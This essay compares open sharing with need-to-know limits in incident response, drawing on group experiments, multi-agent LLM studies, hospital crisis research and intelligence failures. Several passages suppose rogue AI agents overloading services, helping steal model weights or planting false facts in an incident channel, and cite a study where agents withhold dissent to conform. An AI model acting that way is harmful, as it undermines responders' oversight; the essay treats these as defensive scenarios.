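In 2015 Jesse Shore, Ethan Bernstein and David Lazer published an experiment in which networks of 16 people had to work out the details of a fictional terrorist plot from clues. The researchers varied how clustered the networks were, meaning how many of a person's contacts were also in contact with each other. People in densely clustered networks found more varied facts but came up with fewer different theories. They could see their neighbours' answers, and those neighbours had been looking at one another's answers too.

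For incident responders, this means close contact helps while the team is still collecting evidence but encourages herding once people start proposing explanations.

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer followed this up in 2018 by varying how often people were in contact. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesperson problem). Some participants saw their partners' latest routes in every round, some never did, and some saw them only at intervals. People who worked alone found the best route more often than those in constant contact, but their average result was worse. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures, since members had time to try something different and could still learn from each other.

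Unlike incident responders, every participant in the puzzle had the whole map, so there was no scattered information to pool. Participants could also measure which of two routes was shorter, while responders comparing two explanations may not know for days which is better. The result therefore supports taking breaks from exchanging theories, but it provides little evidence about withholding facts.

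A company could apply both studies by sharing logs and observations freely among the responders while two small teams develop explanations separately and compare them every hour or so. Neither experiment tested that exact arrangement, and an hour may be too long if model weights are being stolen. But it limits only the exchange of opinions and hides no evidence, so it hinders the response much less than an ordinary compartment does.

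### Groups of AI agents

AI models now help with investigations, and a company may give one agent the network logs, another the training records and a third the staff reports. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested how well groups of agents pool scattered information, using 65 hidden-profile tasks and 15 models. Groups with the facts split among them reached the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

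The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. Human groups improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, and groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3%. When given all the facts, GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% and people scored 60.4%. The model was therefore better than people at reasoning from the evidence but worse at obtaining it from its partners.

Larger groups gained less from talking to each other. Three agents gained about 35 percentage points and seven gained less than one, although the larger groups worked on different tasks. Longer conversations didn't help either, as GPT-4.1 did worse after 20 rounds than after 15. Telling the agents to share everything raised its score only to 46.7%.

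Li and colleagues then changed the rules of the conversation, using 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents talked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A separate agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent offered one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then weighed the evidence | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message automatically included all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

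The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. The approach in the third row looks more useful to a company that wants to keep some secrets, because it recovers much of the benefit and lets each agent choose what to reveal. But in the example task Li and colleagues print, each agent holds just one private fact, so offering one or two facts per turn could amount to full disclosure. Choosing what to reveal would be much harder for an agent with ten thousand lines of logs.

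Those models date from 2025, but at least one newer model shows the same weakness. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that groups of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 43% of the tasks when they spoke in fixed turns, compared with 95% when the model had all the facts. Across 12 models, groups speaking in fixed turns averaged 26%. The researchers then added a controller that tracked each agent's beliefs and chose who should speak next and whether to ask for new evidence or a challenge. Using simple rules, the controller raised the average to 83%. Performance dropped most when it could no longer call on agents that had said little.

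People who chair incident calls could try the same thing at no cost, though it may not work as well with humans. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,475 people, in groups of five, used scattered facts to choose a host city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got them to share more, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. A group can share more and still choose wrongly if nobody mentions the fact it needs.

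Agents may also hold back disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tested nine models and found that instructions to value cohesion made agents more likely to repeat the majority's answer and made their teams fail more often. Agents that privately kept their own answer were better at correcting a false consensus. A company that asks its models to be agreeable may therefore be making them worse at investigating incidents.

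Appointing a dissenter does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the rest, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. Responders would have to test the model they plan to use.

It is also too early to conclude that people always pool facts better than models. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) finds that, in a logic puzzle where players choose cards to turn over, human groups almost always mention a card that only one member picked, while AI groups often don't. But players have a reason to defend a card they picked, because it is part of their own answer, whereas the facts in a hidden profile usually count against what their owner believes.

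### Colleagues with something to lose

Most participants in these experiments were strangers who would never meet again, so the results may be too pessimistic for established teams. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit, but when the clues were scattered, groups with at least two members who knew each other did better. Security engineers who work together every day may have this advantage, but they may first meet the alignment researcher during the incident.

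Employees also have motives that are missing from an hour-long laboratory experiment. Rajivan notes that companies often reward analysts for the attacks they detect individually, which encourages them to save what they know for later, but his volunteers had no such incentive. Simulator experiments with physicians include professional habits and more pressure, but a company's internal politics are harder to reproduce.

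The largest gap in these experiments is that no group lost anything when a fact got out, so they bear only on the error-spotting half of the leak-and-catch model. They can't show how many people it is best to tell, or how much useful evidence responders would still volunteer if they thought a colleague was the thief. The experiments also used only true facts. In a real incident, an intruder or an agent with access to the incident channel could plant a false one, and a group that had learned to pay special attention to facts only one member knew would be easier to mislead.

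## Hospital studies of teams in a crisis

Hospital staff handle emergencies every day, so researchers can compare many similar cases instead of starting from one famous disaster. Hospitals also routinely count errors, deaths and transfers to intensive care. Unlike most volunteers in laboratory experiments, hospital staff are legally bound to keep confidential the information they have to share quickly in an emergency. However, hospital emergencies do not involve an adversary.

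### The chart nobody reported

Tschan and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, gave 20 groups of physicians the same simulated emergency. The patient was having a severe allergic reaction, but some symptoms also fitted a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung. Six groups found the right diagnosis on their own, eight found it with help and six missed it.

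The researchers expected three habits to go with a correct diagnosis: considering more information, reasoning explicitly, and "talking to the room", or addressing everyone present instead of one colleague. The results supported explicit reasoning and talking to the room, but not considering more information. A physician who only names a diagnosis gives colleagues little to check. If she says she suspects a drug because the patient's blood pressure fell just after it was injected, someone who knows of another possible cause can object.

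The experiment had only 20 groups and did not randomly assign which ones reasoned aloud, so it can't show that reasoning aloud produced the right answers. Physicians who were already close to the right answer may have had more reasoning to share.

The way physicians used the patient's chart is more worrying for incident responders. They often read pivotal information in it and didn't mention it. Their colleagues had seen them read the chart and took their silence to mean that it held nothing important. Psychologists call a group's shared sense of who knows what its transactive memory. Tschan and colleagues call this version illusory because the group relied on a colleague to pass on what he had read, and he didn't.

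The same thing can easily happen in an incident channel. If an engineer writes only that she has read the monitoring logs, the others will probably assume that the logs are clean and not open them. Nobody restricted access to the chart, and the physician who read it could have told the whole room, but he apparently didn't see why the fact mattered. Adding five more people to the room might not have helped, but it might have helped to require anyone who reads a source to report what it contains, including the dull parts.

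Some physicians also heard a difference between the patient's two lungs, as they would expect with a pneumothorax, although the simulator played the same sounds on both sides. Responders who already have a theory can therefore misperceive evidence as well as misinterpret it.

### Noticing a broken bag

*More and Less Effective Updating* (2019), by the physician and organisational researcher Marlys Christianson, analysed videos of 19 emergency department teams treating a simulated boy who was struggling to breathe. The bag they used to pump oxygen into his lungs was broken, and the fault was in plain view. According to *Two essential traits of high-performing teams*, from the Rotman Insights Hub at her university, eight teams realised the bag was broken and replaced it within five minutes. The others took longer or never worked it out.

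Christianson broke the work of revising an explanation into stages, and the teams differed at each one.

| Stage | More effective teams | Less effective teams |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Watched for cues, interpreted them quickly, confirmed them with colleagues and followed how they changed | Overlooked or misread cues, or did not confirm them with anyone |
| Explaining | Investigated the cues and developed plausible explanations | Put off investigating and took longer to think of causes |
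| Testing | Tested explanations quickly and watched for the effect | Delayed tests, often because patient care distracted them |

A nurse might notice that the boy's oxygen level is still falling even though a colleague is squeezing the bag. She says so, and another nurse checks the reading. They think the cause could be a blocked airway, a collapsed lung or a faulty bag. Swapping the bag takes seconds, so they try that first and watch whether his oxygen level rises.

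Delay made the problem harder to solve. The boy kept getting worse, and if nobody replaced the bag, he eventually went into cardiac arrest. The team then had many more urgent tasks and less time to ask why he was ill. The better teams kept both treating him and looking for the cause. Christianson recommends pausing at set times to check whether the work is achieving its targets.

An AI company's responders could make the same mistake by restarting a failing service again and again. Each restart is sensible, but together they can take up the time the responders need to find out that an agent is overloading the service. Someone on the team should be responsible for explaining the failure and not for keeping the service running.

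Every member of these teams could see the bag, so wider access would not have helped the slower teams. But the study doesn't show how much a company would gain by teaching the better teams' habits, since those teams may have done better because their members were more skilled.

### Huddles and deadlines

*Improving Situation Awareness to Reduce Unrecognized Clinical Deterioration and Serious Safety Events* (Brady, Muething and colleagues, 2012) describes how staff at Cincinnati Children's Hospital tried to improve awareness across the whole hospital when children on ordinary wards were getting worse without anyone responding in time. To identify children who had probably needed help sooner, they counted emergency transfers to intensive care in which a child needed a breathing tube, drugs to support the circulation or at least three rapid doses of fluid, either before arriving or within an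 hour afterwards.

Two investigators reviewed 100 past cases and found at least one of five warning signs in every one:

- the family was worried about the child's safety
- the child was receiving a high-risk treatment, or one unfamiliar to that ward
- the child had a high score on a standard early-warning scale
- a clinician had a gut feeling that the child was close to the edge
- there was a communication problem that might affect safety

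The review covered only cases that had gone wrong or ended in intensive care, so it doesn't show how often the same signs appear in children who stay well. The gut-feeling category is still worth copying because it lets a junior nurse, or a junior engineer, raise a concern before she can prove anything.

From March 2010, bedside nurses on all 14 wards checked for the five signs. They met the nurse in charge of the ward every four hours, and a senior trainee doctor joined them when they found a risk. Three times a day, the nurses in charge took unresolved problems to a hospital-wide meeting that lasted less than half an hour. An experienced paediatrician with authority to intervene attended the meeting.

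Ward teams in this system dealt with 90% to 95% of the risks themselves, and in the first year people at the hospital-wide meeting typically heard about two. Senior staff had an overview of the whole hospital without reading every child's notes, which is roughly what a company wants from a working need-to-know system.

At first the results were disappointing. Emergency transfers fell but then returned to their old level, even though staff were still holding the meetings. The team found that staff had identified the risk in the vast majority of these cases but had neither dealt with it fully nor called for help. Even the plans for the sickest children contained phrases such as "continue to observe".

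The hospital then asked staff to make a fuller plan for each child at risk. They had to propose a change in treatment, explain it to the whole care team, predict its effect, set a deadline for that effect and decide whom to call if it didn't happen. After this practice spread through the wards in September 2011, the rate fell from its original 4.4 transfers per 10,000 patient-days to 2.4. The time between serious safety events, which had been about 100 days, twice exceeded 400.

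Responders at an AI company might agree to bring in the alignment team if disabling a backup job doesn't stop an unexplained flow of data by three o'clock. They can then start with a small group without relying on that group to notice that its own theory has failed. Overconfidence also does less harm, because they choose the deadline before they become attached to an explanation.

### Better handoffs

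When doctors change shifts, the incoming doctor relies on what the outgoing doctor passes on. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a way to improve these handoffs in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They taught trainee doctors to follow a fixed order, called I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates what she has heard so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

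The researchers measured errors for six months before the training and for the same six months of the year afterwards, across 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

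Errors fell by 23% and the harm they caused fell by 30%. The small changes in medication errors and in harm not caused by errors could have been due to chance. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Doctors gave better information to the colleagues taking over from them without having to tell more people, so a company could use the same method inside a compartment when an incident runs overnight and responders change shifts.

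The reduction in errors varied widely between hospitals. Handoffs improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without it the overall reduction would have been about 17%. More than half of the overall reduction came from two categories, "other and multifactorial" errors and errors in taking a history or examining the patient. The second category fell from 43 cases to none, which might partly reflect a change in how staff recorded or classified errors.

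### What before-and-after studies can miss

Both hospital programmes compared a period before a change with a period after it, but other things may also have changed in the meantime, such as staffing, the mix of patients or how carefully people reported mistakes. Hospitals also tend to start improvement programmes after a bad spell, and an unusually bad rate will often drop by itself. At Cincinnati, anyone who had stopped counting after the initial fall in the first year could have reported a success that did not last.

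Starmer and colleagues addressed some of these problems. They introduced the training in three waves, compared the same months of the year, and had physicians classify suspected errors without knowing which period the cases came from. Harm that did not involve an error hardly changed, which is some evidence against a general improvement in patients' health or decline in reporting. But the nurses who collected the cases did know the period. Brady and colleagues studied one hospital, had no comparison group, and acknowledge that they did not measure situation awareness itself.

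Later evidence is mostly favourable, but it gets weaker as the measures get stricter. In a 2023 study of I-PASS at 32 hospitals, Starmer's group found that handoff-related harm reported by trainees fell by 47%, though trainees who have just taken a course may report harm differently. In a randomised trial in eight intensive care units, published in 2018, Parent and colleagues found that standardised handoffs left fewer clinicians unprepared for their shift, but did not detect shorter stays in intensive care.

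*Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* describes a model that combined an early-warning score with a fixed handover format. Nursing-related harm was lower while staff used the model, but the researchers caution that there were too few transfers to intensive care to prove an effect.

Huddles don't necessarily make it easier to challenge a superior. In *A Safety Huddle Intervention in In-Patient Surgical Units*, nurses' scores improved on six of nine measures after 12 weeks, including how well they monitored the situation and how often they raised problems. The score for whether the unit's climate encouraged speaking up also rose, but not significantly. The scores come from questionnaires, so they can't show whether patients were safer.

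Rank is a serious obstacle to shared awareness in hospitals. *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making* is based on interviews with 16 trainee doctors about group decisions that had gone badly. In every case of groupthink they described, they had followed the senior doctor's view, and none of them mentioned a nurse in these stories. Yet nurses often know more about which patients are in danger. In one children's intensive care unit, nurses correctly recognised 82% of the high-risk patients, while trainee doctors recognised 67%. An engineer who watches an AI system all day is not an exact equivalent of a nurse, but she may also be missing from the meeting where her managers decide what is wrong with the system.

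Communication failures still occur in hospitals. Ehret, Hemway and colleagues (2025) report in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* that several investigations at a New York children's hospital all identified staff communication as a root cause. Such findings are easy to reach in hindsight, so this one is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

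Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services. Criminals spent eight weeks inside its network before encrypting its systems with Conti ransomware early on 14 May 2021. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned from PwC, describes several warnings from the days before the encryption. One hospital found malicious activity on 10 May. Another, "Hospital A", sent alerts to the HSE's central technology office on 12 May. The next day, the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with.

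The HSE did investigate, and on 13 May it traced two suspicious network addresses to its own servers, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*. But in an email between HSE teams, staff wrongly concluded that the activity had started at Hospital A, when it had spread from the HSE to the hospital. Because of this mistake, the HSE did not ask for outside experts or contact Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Ireland's Department of Health received an alert the same day, contacted the centre and kept the ransomware out of most of its systems.

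The HSE had received the alerts, so withheld information can't explain the failure. The immediate cause was misjudgement, but weaknesses in the organisation made it more likely. PwC found that the HSE's cybersecurity staff, about 15 people working full-time, lacked the necessary expertise, that no senior person was responsible for cybersecurity, and that the HSE had no effective way to monitor alerts across the network. It recommended a documented process for handling security alerts, including those from connected organisations such as Hospital A. Someone outside the HSE examining the same logs on 13 May might have seen which way the attack was spreading. The department's success suggests that calling the national centre was worthwhile, although the department had its own security supplier and a different network to defend.

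After the ransomware ran, the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This cut off the attackers, but staff also lost access to email, networked phones, patient records and laboratory systems. They turned to mobile phones, analogue lines, fax machines and in-person meetings. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. The HSE's chief executive said there was no indication that any patient had died as a result, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*.

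Neither headquarters nor the hospitals had complete information. The response teams had no prepared list of the most important clinical systems, so at first they could not focus on restoring them. Headquarters needed to know what the hospitals had lost, and the hospitals needed instructions suited to local circumstances, but their usual means of communication were gone. Managers set up a war room in another organisation's offices the day after the attack and opened a full situation centre six days later. PwC advised the HSE to keep network diagrams and equipment lists in a separate cloud store, and to set up and test an out-of-band channel that both technical staff and ordinary employees could use.

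An AI company that shuts down its internal network to stop an agent would face the same problem. Its out-of-band channel has to reach more people than the original responders, since the company may suddenly need to hear from other engineers. The Irish case offers little evidence about when to keep those people uninformed, because once the ransom notes appeared, everyone knew about the attack and the attackers knew that they did.

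### Opening a private record in an emergency

Medical privacy law balances need-to-know limits against speed. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally requires hospitals to use, request or disclose only the patient information that is the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. A hospital billing an insurer, for example, should not attach the patient's entire medical history.

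The rule does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information for treatment. If an emergency doctor calls another hospital about an unconscious patient, the person who answers does not have to guess which old test result might matter, as she would under ordinary need-to-know. She can send the full record and let the doctor making the diagnosis decide what is relevant.

The exemption covers only requests and disclosures, so a hospital must still decide which groups of its own staff may use which information. Its policy can let doctors and nurses see whole records when they need them for treatment, and let receptionists see much less. Other clinicians generally need the patient's permission to see notes that a psychotherapist keeps separately, even for treatment.

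An equivalent rule at an AI company would let anyone assigned to diagnose an incident see all the technical evidence about it, while people who only need to carry out a task would get a summary. The hard part is deciding who belongs in the first group, which is often unclear at an AI company, although hospitals can usually tell who is treating a patient.

Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, deals with some of these unexpected needs. When a clinician tries to open a record outside her normal permissions, the system displays a warning that the record is restricted and requires her to enter a reason. Once she does, the record opens immediately, and the system logs her name, the time and her reason so that someone can review them later. HIPAA's security rule requires a procedure for getting electronic records in an emergency and a way to record and examine activity in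 the systems that hold them, but it does not prescribe this design.

In some hospitals, exceptional access has become routine. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied access logs from a Norwegian hospital system in 2006 and found that, within a month, more than 40% of users had used exceptional access, and that staff had used it for more than half of the patients whose records they opened. Many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases that were no use to a reviewer. The researchers concluded that the log, which held almost 300,000 entries for the month, was too large to audit for misuse. Reading the entries at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 people.

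Those numbers mean the ordinary permissions were too narrow for the way people worked. A company that adopts break-glass access should therefore count how often employees use it. If they use it every day, the company needs to widen the ordinary permissions, because nobody will be able to pick out a suspicious log entry among thousands of legitimate ones.

Software can make the audit manageable. Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre showed in 2011, with data from the University of Michigan's health system, that a program could link about 94% of accesses to an ordinary explanation in the hospital's records, such as the patient's appointment with the person who opened the file. Reviewers could then concentrate on the rest. An AI company could do something similar with shift rosters and incident assignments, although legitimate access will look unusual during a new kind of incident.

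Prompt follow-up seems to matter a great deal. John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai reported in 2022 on 444 employees of a large medical centre who had opened patients' records without authorisation. Of those who received a warning email, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of those who received none. That is a large difference for such a small intervention, but the trial was not randomised, and Culbertson ran a company that sells access-monitoring software, so the true effect may be smaller.

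Audits deter people who are curious and want to keep their jobs. In 2023 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, paid $240,000 to settle a federal investigation into 23 security guards who had looked at the records of 419 patients without a work reason. People like these guards might well stop after a warning. A spy who needs to open an incident file only once may accept that the company will identify him the next day, and an agent using a stolen password has no job to lose. Break-glass access therefore suits incidents involving a faulty model much better than those involving a suspected theft. A company could alert the incident lead as soon as someone opens one of the most sensitive files, but that person would have read some of it before anyone reacted.

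Confidentiality can also make people more willing to share. *The Child Health PSO at 10 Years* describes members-only meetings where children's hospitals discuss their safety failures with one another. Federal law protects these discussions as privileged and confidential. The hospitals exclude outsiders so that staff can talk about mistakes they might otherwise hide. The organisation that runs the meetings separately alerts its members to dangers that could recur elsewhere.

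## Intelligence and military inquiries

Armies and intelligence agencies, unlike most hospital teams, work against people who are trying to steal their secrets. Official inquiries and first-hand accounts describe what went wrong when these organisations kept information from their own staff and when they shared it too widely.

### The green water at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, divided its work between sites. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. A plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the explosive form, from the much more common uranium-238. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the workers under them didn't know what they were making. The Army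 wanted everything known at Los Alamos to stay there.

Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring the uranium, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the uranium the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it would explode.

The danger was a sudden chain reaction, which can kill people nearby with radiation. The Army had considered this and ruled it out, because the plant would never hold the 20 kilograms or so of purified uranium that a bomb needed. But water slows neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and slow neutrons split uranium much more effectively. According to Feynman, a hundredth of that amount could be enough in water.

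The Army was therefore withholding physics that it had misunderstood. Need-to-know relies on the holder of a secret to judge who else needs it, and the officers couldn't judge that because they didn't know the hazard existed. The physicists who could have corrected them worked at another site and had not seen the plant.

When Feynman toured the plant, he found the problem was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Only someone who knew both the physics and the building's layout could have seen that danger.

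A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's engineers safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that they could not follow the rules unless they understood them. He added, as Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer had told him to, that the laboratory would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant, whereas a list of rules could have covered only the dangers Feynman had already found.

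Feynman tells a similar story about a group of young technicians at Los Alamos, who ran punched-card machines to calculate how the bomb would explode. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they worked at night without supervision, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. That is nine times the earlier rate, but the explanation was probably not the only cause. Feynman had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the group, and the technicians had also started running two or three problems through the machines at once.

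All this comes from one participant's recollections in a lecture about 30 years later, and he is the hero of most of its stories. But the hazard was real. In 1999, two workers at Tokaimura in Japan died after a uranium solution started a chain reaction in a tank. Their employer had taught them little about the danger.

The Army also had good reason to worry about spies. Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs was passing secrets to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, and another Soviet agent, George Koval, worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge. Keeping the plant's engineers ignorant did nothing to stop Fuchs, whose job gave him access to the secrets. Koval's case better supports the Army's policy. But the engineers needed to learn how neutrons behave, and they could do so without seeing the bomb's design. Similarly, an AI company can warn many employees about a jailbreak without circulating its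 text.

### The Iran hostage rescue

On 24 April 1980, eight American helicopters took off from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to help rescue the hostages Iranian militants had taken at the US embassy in Tehran. They were to refuel at a site called Desert One and pick up the soldiers who would carry out the rescue. The plan required at least six working helicopters at that point. Only five were fit to continue, so the commanders cancelled the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight men died.

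The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) contains the findings of six senior officers led by retired admiral James Holloway. They agreed that the rescue could succeed only if it stayed secret, but found that the planners had given up a good deal to keep it secret.

| What planners did, largely for secrecy | What followed | What Holloway's group would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their own plan | The Joint Chiefs relied on spoken briefings and apparently never had a complete written plan | Have a few experienced outsiders criticise the plan as it developed |
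| Kept weather forecasters away from the pilots | Dust along the route surprised the pilots | Let forecasters and pilots talk directly |
| Sent no aircraft ahead to check the weather | The helicopters flew into the dust without warning | Send a transport aircraft along the route first |
| Never fully rehearsed the stop at Desert One | Some pilots did not recognise the people giving them orders | Hold a full rehearsal at a similar site |
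| Kept strict radio silence | One pilot turned back without knowing that the weather ahead was clear | Send vital facts over secure radio |
| Kept the force small | Too few helicopters could continue | Take at least ten |

The task force's forecasters had information about the dust by December 1979. Their section of the plan eventually included a table of how often it occurred, by place and month. But an intelligence officer carried their reports to the pilots, and the pilots said nobody had mentioned dust. Holloway's group thought conversation between forecasters and pilots was the best way to raise the important questions. A pilot might have asked, for example, what could block his view on a cloudless night. The group admitted such talks would probably not have changed the outcome, since the forecast for that night didn't predict the dust.

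Radio silence did more obvious damage. The pilot of Helicopter 5 turned back in the dust after some of his instruments failed. He was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. The crew of the leading transport aircraft knew the weather at Desert One was good, but nobody told him, and he later said he would probably have continued if he had known. His would have been the sixth working helicopter at Desert One. Even with six, the next stage might have been at risk because the others arrived late.

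The crew of Helicopter 6 landed and abandoned it after a cockpit warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade. Helicopters of this type had flown more than 38,000 hours without such a crack, and the same warning had appeared in training. Nobody hid these facts from the crew. The task force had assembled its helicopter unit just for the mission, and Holloway's group thought an established squadron's staff might have looked into the warning beforehand.

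A small force also left little margin for breakdowns. Suppose each helicopter independently has a one-in-five chance of dropping out. A force of eight would then have the necessary six left about 80% of the time, and a force of 11 about 99% of the time. The real gain would have been smaller because one dust cloud can affect every helicopter at once. Still, Holloway's group found that only secrecy had kept the planners from sending 11.

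Several of the group's remedies would have meant telling only a few more people the secret. Ten extra people add at most two percentage points to the chance of a leak, using the illustrative figures from the leak-and-catch model. A full rehearsal or a larger force carried more risk, because outsiders might notice the aircraft.

Sharing information also caused a problem. Someone gave the helicopter crews an unevaluated report about enemy radar that contradicted the analysts' final conclusions. The report may have influenced how high some pilots flew. Raw evidence helps people who can assess it, but a pilot about to take off has no time to do so.

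Holloway's group called its judgement on secrecy its most difficult one. The secret had held, even though some people on the edges of the operation had guessed what was happening, and nobody could say how far the planners could have relaxed secrecy before the plan leaked. The group also concluded that no single action had caused the failure and that all the alternatives it suggested, taken together, could not have guaranteed success. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hostage-rescue mission's weak link* went further, suggesting that secrecy might well have sabotaged the attempt. An internal government memo, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, said the report was too hard on some aspects of security but agreed that secrecy had worsened most of the other major problems.

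### Separate leads before September 11

In the Iran mission, secrecy separated specialists within one task force. Before al-Qaeda's September 11, 2001, attacks, agencies with different jobs and rules each held part of the evidence. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, traced in its 2004 report how those agencies lost track of two future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi.

In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. It did not tell the FBI or put him on the terrorist watchlist. In March the CIA received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people opened the cable, but none acted on it.

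On June 11, 2001, three analysts met in New York with FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. The commission calls two of the analysts "Jane", from the FBI, and "Dave", from the CIA. Jane showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why someone had taken the pictures and where the rest were.

| Who | What they knew | Why it went no further |
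|---|---|---|
| Jane | Intercepts linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East | The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from the Justice Department |
| Dave | Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and Mihdhar's link to a planner of the *Cole* bombing | Nobody asked him directly, and he said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information |
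| The New York agents | The same facility, from their work on an earlier bombing | They did not know that Mihdhar had any connection with it |

This was a hidden profile with restrictions on what people could say. Jane assumed that Dave would volunteer any answers he had, much as the physicians in the simulated emergency assumed that a colleague would mention anything important in the chart. The agents left without the facts that might have led them to look for Mihdhar. Two days later he received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

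### How "the wall" grew

Jane worried about "the wall", officials' name for the barriers between intelligence and criminal investigations. Its origins were reasonable. Under a 1978 law, a special court could approve surveillance to gather foreign intelligence, but prosecutors were not supposed to use that power to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. In 1995 the attorney general issued procedures for passing intelligence from the FBI to prosecutors. The procedures required officials to share information and regulated how they did so.

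The 9/11 Commission describes how practice became stricter than the procedures required. A Justice Department office made itself the only channel to prosecutors, a role the procedures didn't give it. FBI leaders and others then restricted sharing between intelligence agents and criminal agents, even within one squad, although the procedures covered only sharing with prosecutors. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe they could not share any material from this kind of surveillance with criminal investigators, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them at all. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that officials were not sharing information as the procedures intended.

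In August 2001 another FBI analyst found the old cables, and the bureau learned that Mihdhar had entered the country. According to the 9/11 Commission, a *Cole* investigator wanted to join the search, but Jane told him that the wall excluded him and that he should destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that someone would die someday. The rules allowed him to search for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case, and the agency that had made the intercepts had approved sharing them with him. Instead, the search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Jane had marked the request "Routine", which gave him 30 days, and he was still working on it on September 11.

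An AI company could create its own wall by telling staff that they may be fired for discussing an incident with the wrong person. Cautious employees will probably avoid conversations that the company would have allowed. A restriction should therefore name someone who can quickly say whether an employee may share something.

Other leads were missed without anyone withholding them. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, might be sending students to American flight schools. He addressed his memo to managers at headquarters, who did not see it until after the attacks. In another case, a CIA officer interviewed a source in a language that his FBI colleague didn't understand, and usually didn't translate for him. The source identified an al-Qaeda figure in one of the Kuala Lumpur photographs, but the CIA recorded this in reports that the FBI agent couldn't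 access. The two men were friends, and the officer may not have realised that the identification mattered.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database, but it waited for a request. The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests while no attending physician makes them work as a team. The problem was partly what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, and looser access rules would not have given anyone the job of managing the case.

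### The problem of hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor that a warning looks clear only after the disaster. Before that, it is mixed in with many other warnings and could mean several things. The 9/11 Commission quoted her and admitted that it was writing with hindsight. The CIA official in charge of counterterrorism recalled that the Kuala Lumpur operation had seemed interesting but was one of many.

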